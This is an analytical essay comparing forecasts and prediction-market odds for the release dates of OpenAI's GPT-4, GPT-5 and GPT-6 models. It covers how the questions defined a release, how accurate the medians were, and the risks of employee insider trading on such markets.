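| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 13 | January 2028 (16 months late) | late May 2027 (almost 9 months late) |

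Both rules miss by about a year on average. They are sometimes too early and sometimes too late, so a forecaster couldn't have fixed them by always adding or subtracting a few months. Someone who concluded from GPT-4 that OpenAI takes longer than expected would have done worse on GPT-6.

The gaps depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November because it was worried about misuse. If November is the release date, the first gap is 17 months instead of eight, and the last-gap rule predicts GPT-3 for April 2021, ten months late instead of eight months early.

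OpenAI also chooses how to number its models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 it released several models with names such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it could have called one of them GPT-6. Traders could therefore be almost certain that OpenAI would release a new model and still doubt that it would be called GPT-6. On Manifold's market for a new "GPT-5-level" model, which counted anything in the GPT-5 family or a later generation, traders at one point gave a 97% chance of a release by the end of June 2026. In May 2026, they gave only a 9% chance on Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st*.

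### How later questions defined a release

The confusion over Bing in February 2023 affected later rules. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) asked whether GPT-5 would reach the general public that year. It opened on 5 May, and within a week a forecaster had asked whether a release by Microsoft would count. The staff said yes, but if Microsoft used another name, the model had to be clearly the successor to GPT-4, and OpenAI had to have built it or helped build it.

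The same question allowed for OpenAI changing the name, but excluded an update such as GPT-4.5. Anyone had to be able to use the model, for free or through a paid subscription. Manifold's GPT-6 market was stricter about the name, since OpenAI's staff had to refer to the model consistently as GPT-6, but looser about access, since commercial access for "at least some users" was enough.

GPT-6 Astra would have met these two standards for access on different days. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". The limited launch on 3 September seems to satisfy Manifold's wording. The model would not have met RAND's wording until 4 September, when OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux wrote that the rollout had reached Plus, a paid ChatGPT plan.

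Even then, Notebookcheck reported, Plus subscribers could use Astra only in the Work and Codex parts of the product. They needed the Pro plan to use it in the ordinary chat window. A question about "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" could therefore have caused an argument, although the two main definitions gave release dates only one day apart.

### The GPT-5 forecasts

A forecast made the week before a launch should be more accurate than one made the year before, so a fair test of whether forecasters have improved has to compare forecasts made about equally far ahead, which excludes most of the figures that look impressive.

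RAND's forecasters gave a final probability of 2.27% that GPT-5 would be released in 2023, and it wasn't. The question drew 988 forecasts from 176 people. But the final figure comes from the end of the year, when there was almost no time left for a release, so it doesn't show what the forecasters thought in May, when there were rumours that OpenAI had started work on GPT-5 and Altman was denying them.

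Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) has the same problem. The community prediction finished at 99.9% and the answer was yes, but Metaculus resolved the question on 8 August 2025, the day after the announcement. Some of the 393 forecasters may have already known the answer when they entered their predictions.

The last community median on Metaculus's main GPT-5 date question was 14 August, a week after the actual release. The median on a separate question, about when GPT-5 would be available to the general public, was 12 August. These medians are in the wrong order, since OpenAI was very unlikely to release a model to the public before announcing it. The first question had about 1,200 forecasters and the second had 113, and evidently nobody had reconciled the two forecasts. OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on the same day, so the distinction did not affect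 the outcome.

The more useful forecast is the earlier median of 5 July 2025 on the announcement question. It probably dates from 12 March 2025, 148 days before GPT-5 was announced, but may date from 22 December 2024, 228 days before. Either way, the median was 33 days too early, and the announcement fell well inside the middle half of the forecast.

The GPT-5 forecast was good for one made five to seven months ahead. No GPT-4 forecast made that far ahead survives, so we can't tell whether it was an improvement. But the GPT-4 median from February 2023 was off by more days, though it was made much closer to the release, which suggests that the GPT-5 forecasters did well.

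### The GPT-6 forecasts

Metaculus did much worse on GPT-6. The user exmateriae (2025) opened the question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* two weeks after GPT-5 came out, and few people took part. Three forecasts from that autumn survive, the last from a list of similar questions shown beside Barnett's old question on GPT-4. The errors in the table are relative to Astra's launch on 3 September 2026.

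| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Error of median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | 245 days late |
| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | 187 days late |
| 13 November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | 266 days late |

All three forecasts gave less than a 25% chance that GPT-6 would be out by early September 2026. The median also got worse between October and November, when it shifted later by 79 days. With only 16 or 17 forecasters, one or two people could have caused much of that change.

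The median forecasts for GPT-6's release are close to late May 2027, the date given by averaging the gaps between earlier GPT releases. We don't know whether the forecasters did that calculation, but if they did, it would explain their error. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had each taken well over two years, and GPT-6 took 13 months.

These forecasts had horizons of about ten to twelve months, and again there is no GPT-4 forecast with a matching horizon. Barnett's forecasters were 205 days too early with a horizon of more than 18 months. The GPT-6 forecasters had a shorter horizon but were too late by about as much, so there is no sign here that long-range forecasts have improved.

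Forecasts for GPT-4 and GPT-6 can be compared more directly in the last few weeks before each launch. On 19 August 2026, 15 days before Astra came out, 商傳媒 reported that Polymarket traders gave it a 59% chance of release by 15 September and 72% by the end of that month. Traders on Myriad, another prediction market, gave about 39% to the week from 31 August to 6 September, the week it came out. About a month before GPT-4's launch, Metaculus forecasters gave only even odds of a release by May, at least 48 days after the actual date.

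The GPT-6 forecast was clearly better, even allowing for the shorter horizon. But Polymarket's traders had an easier job, since OpenAI had confirmed that the model existed and explained what was delaying it. They also seem to have read the delay sensibly. In July they gave about a 78% chance of a release by 30 September, and the price was only about six percentage points lower after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Some of that fall may reflect the weeks that had passed without a launch.

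### Trading on inside information

In the last weeks before a launch, some people have inside information about the release date. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written by a Manifold employee, describes two social events where someone claimed to be trading on GPT-4 with such information. One of these people had bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost, reportedly because OpenAI delayed the launch.

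Betting everything would have been a mistake even with good information. Suppose shares that pay $1 if the model is out by Friday cost 40 cents, and an employee knows that the launch is planned for Thursday but gives a 20% chance to a delay. Each share is worth 80 cents to the employee, so buying makes sense, but staking everything would carry a 20% chance of losing it all. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, the bettor stakes a fraction (p − q) / (1 − q) of it, where p is the bettor's probability and q is the price. Here that is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds.

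The Manifold employee also pointed out that large, sudden bets like those of February 2023 were a poor way to profit from inside information. An insider would earn more by placing a standing order to buy at slightly above the current price, which would hold the price up without a sudden jump. So the jumps on the chart may have come from careless insiders, or from people who only thought they had inside information.

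Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. OpenAI did not disclose which trades the employee had made, so they may not have concerned release dates.

Wired also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, that flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as an account's age, its past trades and the size of its bets, so some of the traders may just have been lucky. But in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome, which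 is hard to attribute to luck.

OpenAI's rules forbid employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. In May 2026, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) announced fraud and money laundering charges against a Google engineer accused of making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The alleged bets concerned Google's search rankings, not AI releases, but Google told the Associated Press that using confidential information this way was a serious breach of its policies (Fortune, 2026). Apple restricted its employees' use of prediction markets later that year, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

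Supporters of such trades argue that they make prices more accurate. An employee who knows a launch is days away profits by buying until the price reflects it, and everyone else can then see that price for free. The Manifold employee welcomed insiders for this reason. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have also courted insiders as a source of "signal".

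One well-informed person with enough money can move a market's price a long way, but one person in a large crowd can barely shift the community prediction on Metaculus. This may be part of why Manifold's price jumped in February 2023 while Metaculus forecasters stayed cautious.

But insider trading improves accuracy mostly just before a release. Forty hours' warning of a new browser is of little use to a company planning a product around it, and nobody at OpenAI could have given a reliable date for GPT-4 in 2021. Insiders also win their money from other traders. If those traders expect to lose to OpenAI's staff, they have less reason to spend time on careful forecasts months ahead, when forecasts are most useful and insiders have least to add. The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data* quotes the prosecutor in the Google case making a broader version of this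 complaint, that insider trading damages the integrity of markets.

The employer also loses control of its secrets, because rivals can see the price as easily as customers can. Landymore (2026) described the same kind of leak from armed forces in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*.

Another danger is that some AI lab employees can influence a release date as well as know it. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. An employee who worked on such tests and had bet on whether the model would launch in October would have had a financial reason to pass or fail it, depending on the bet.
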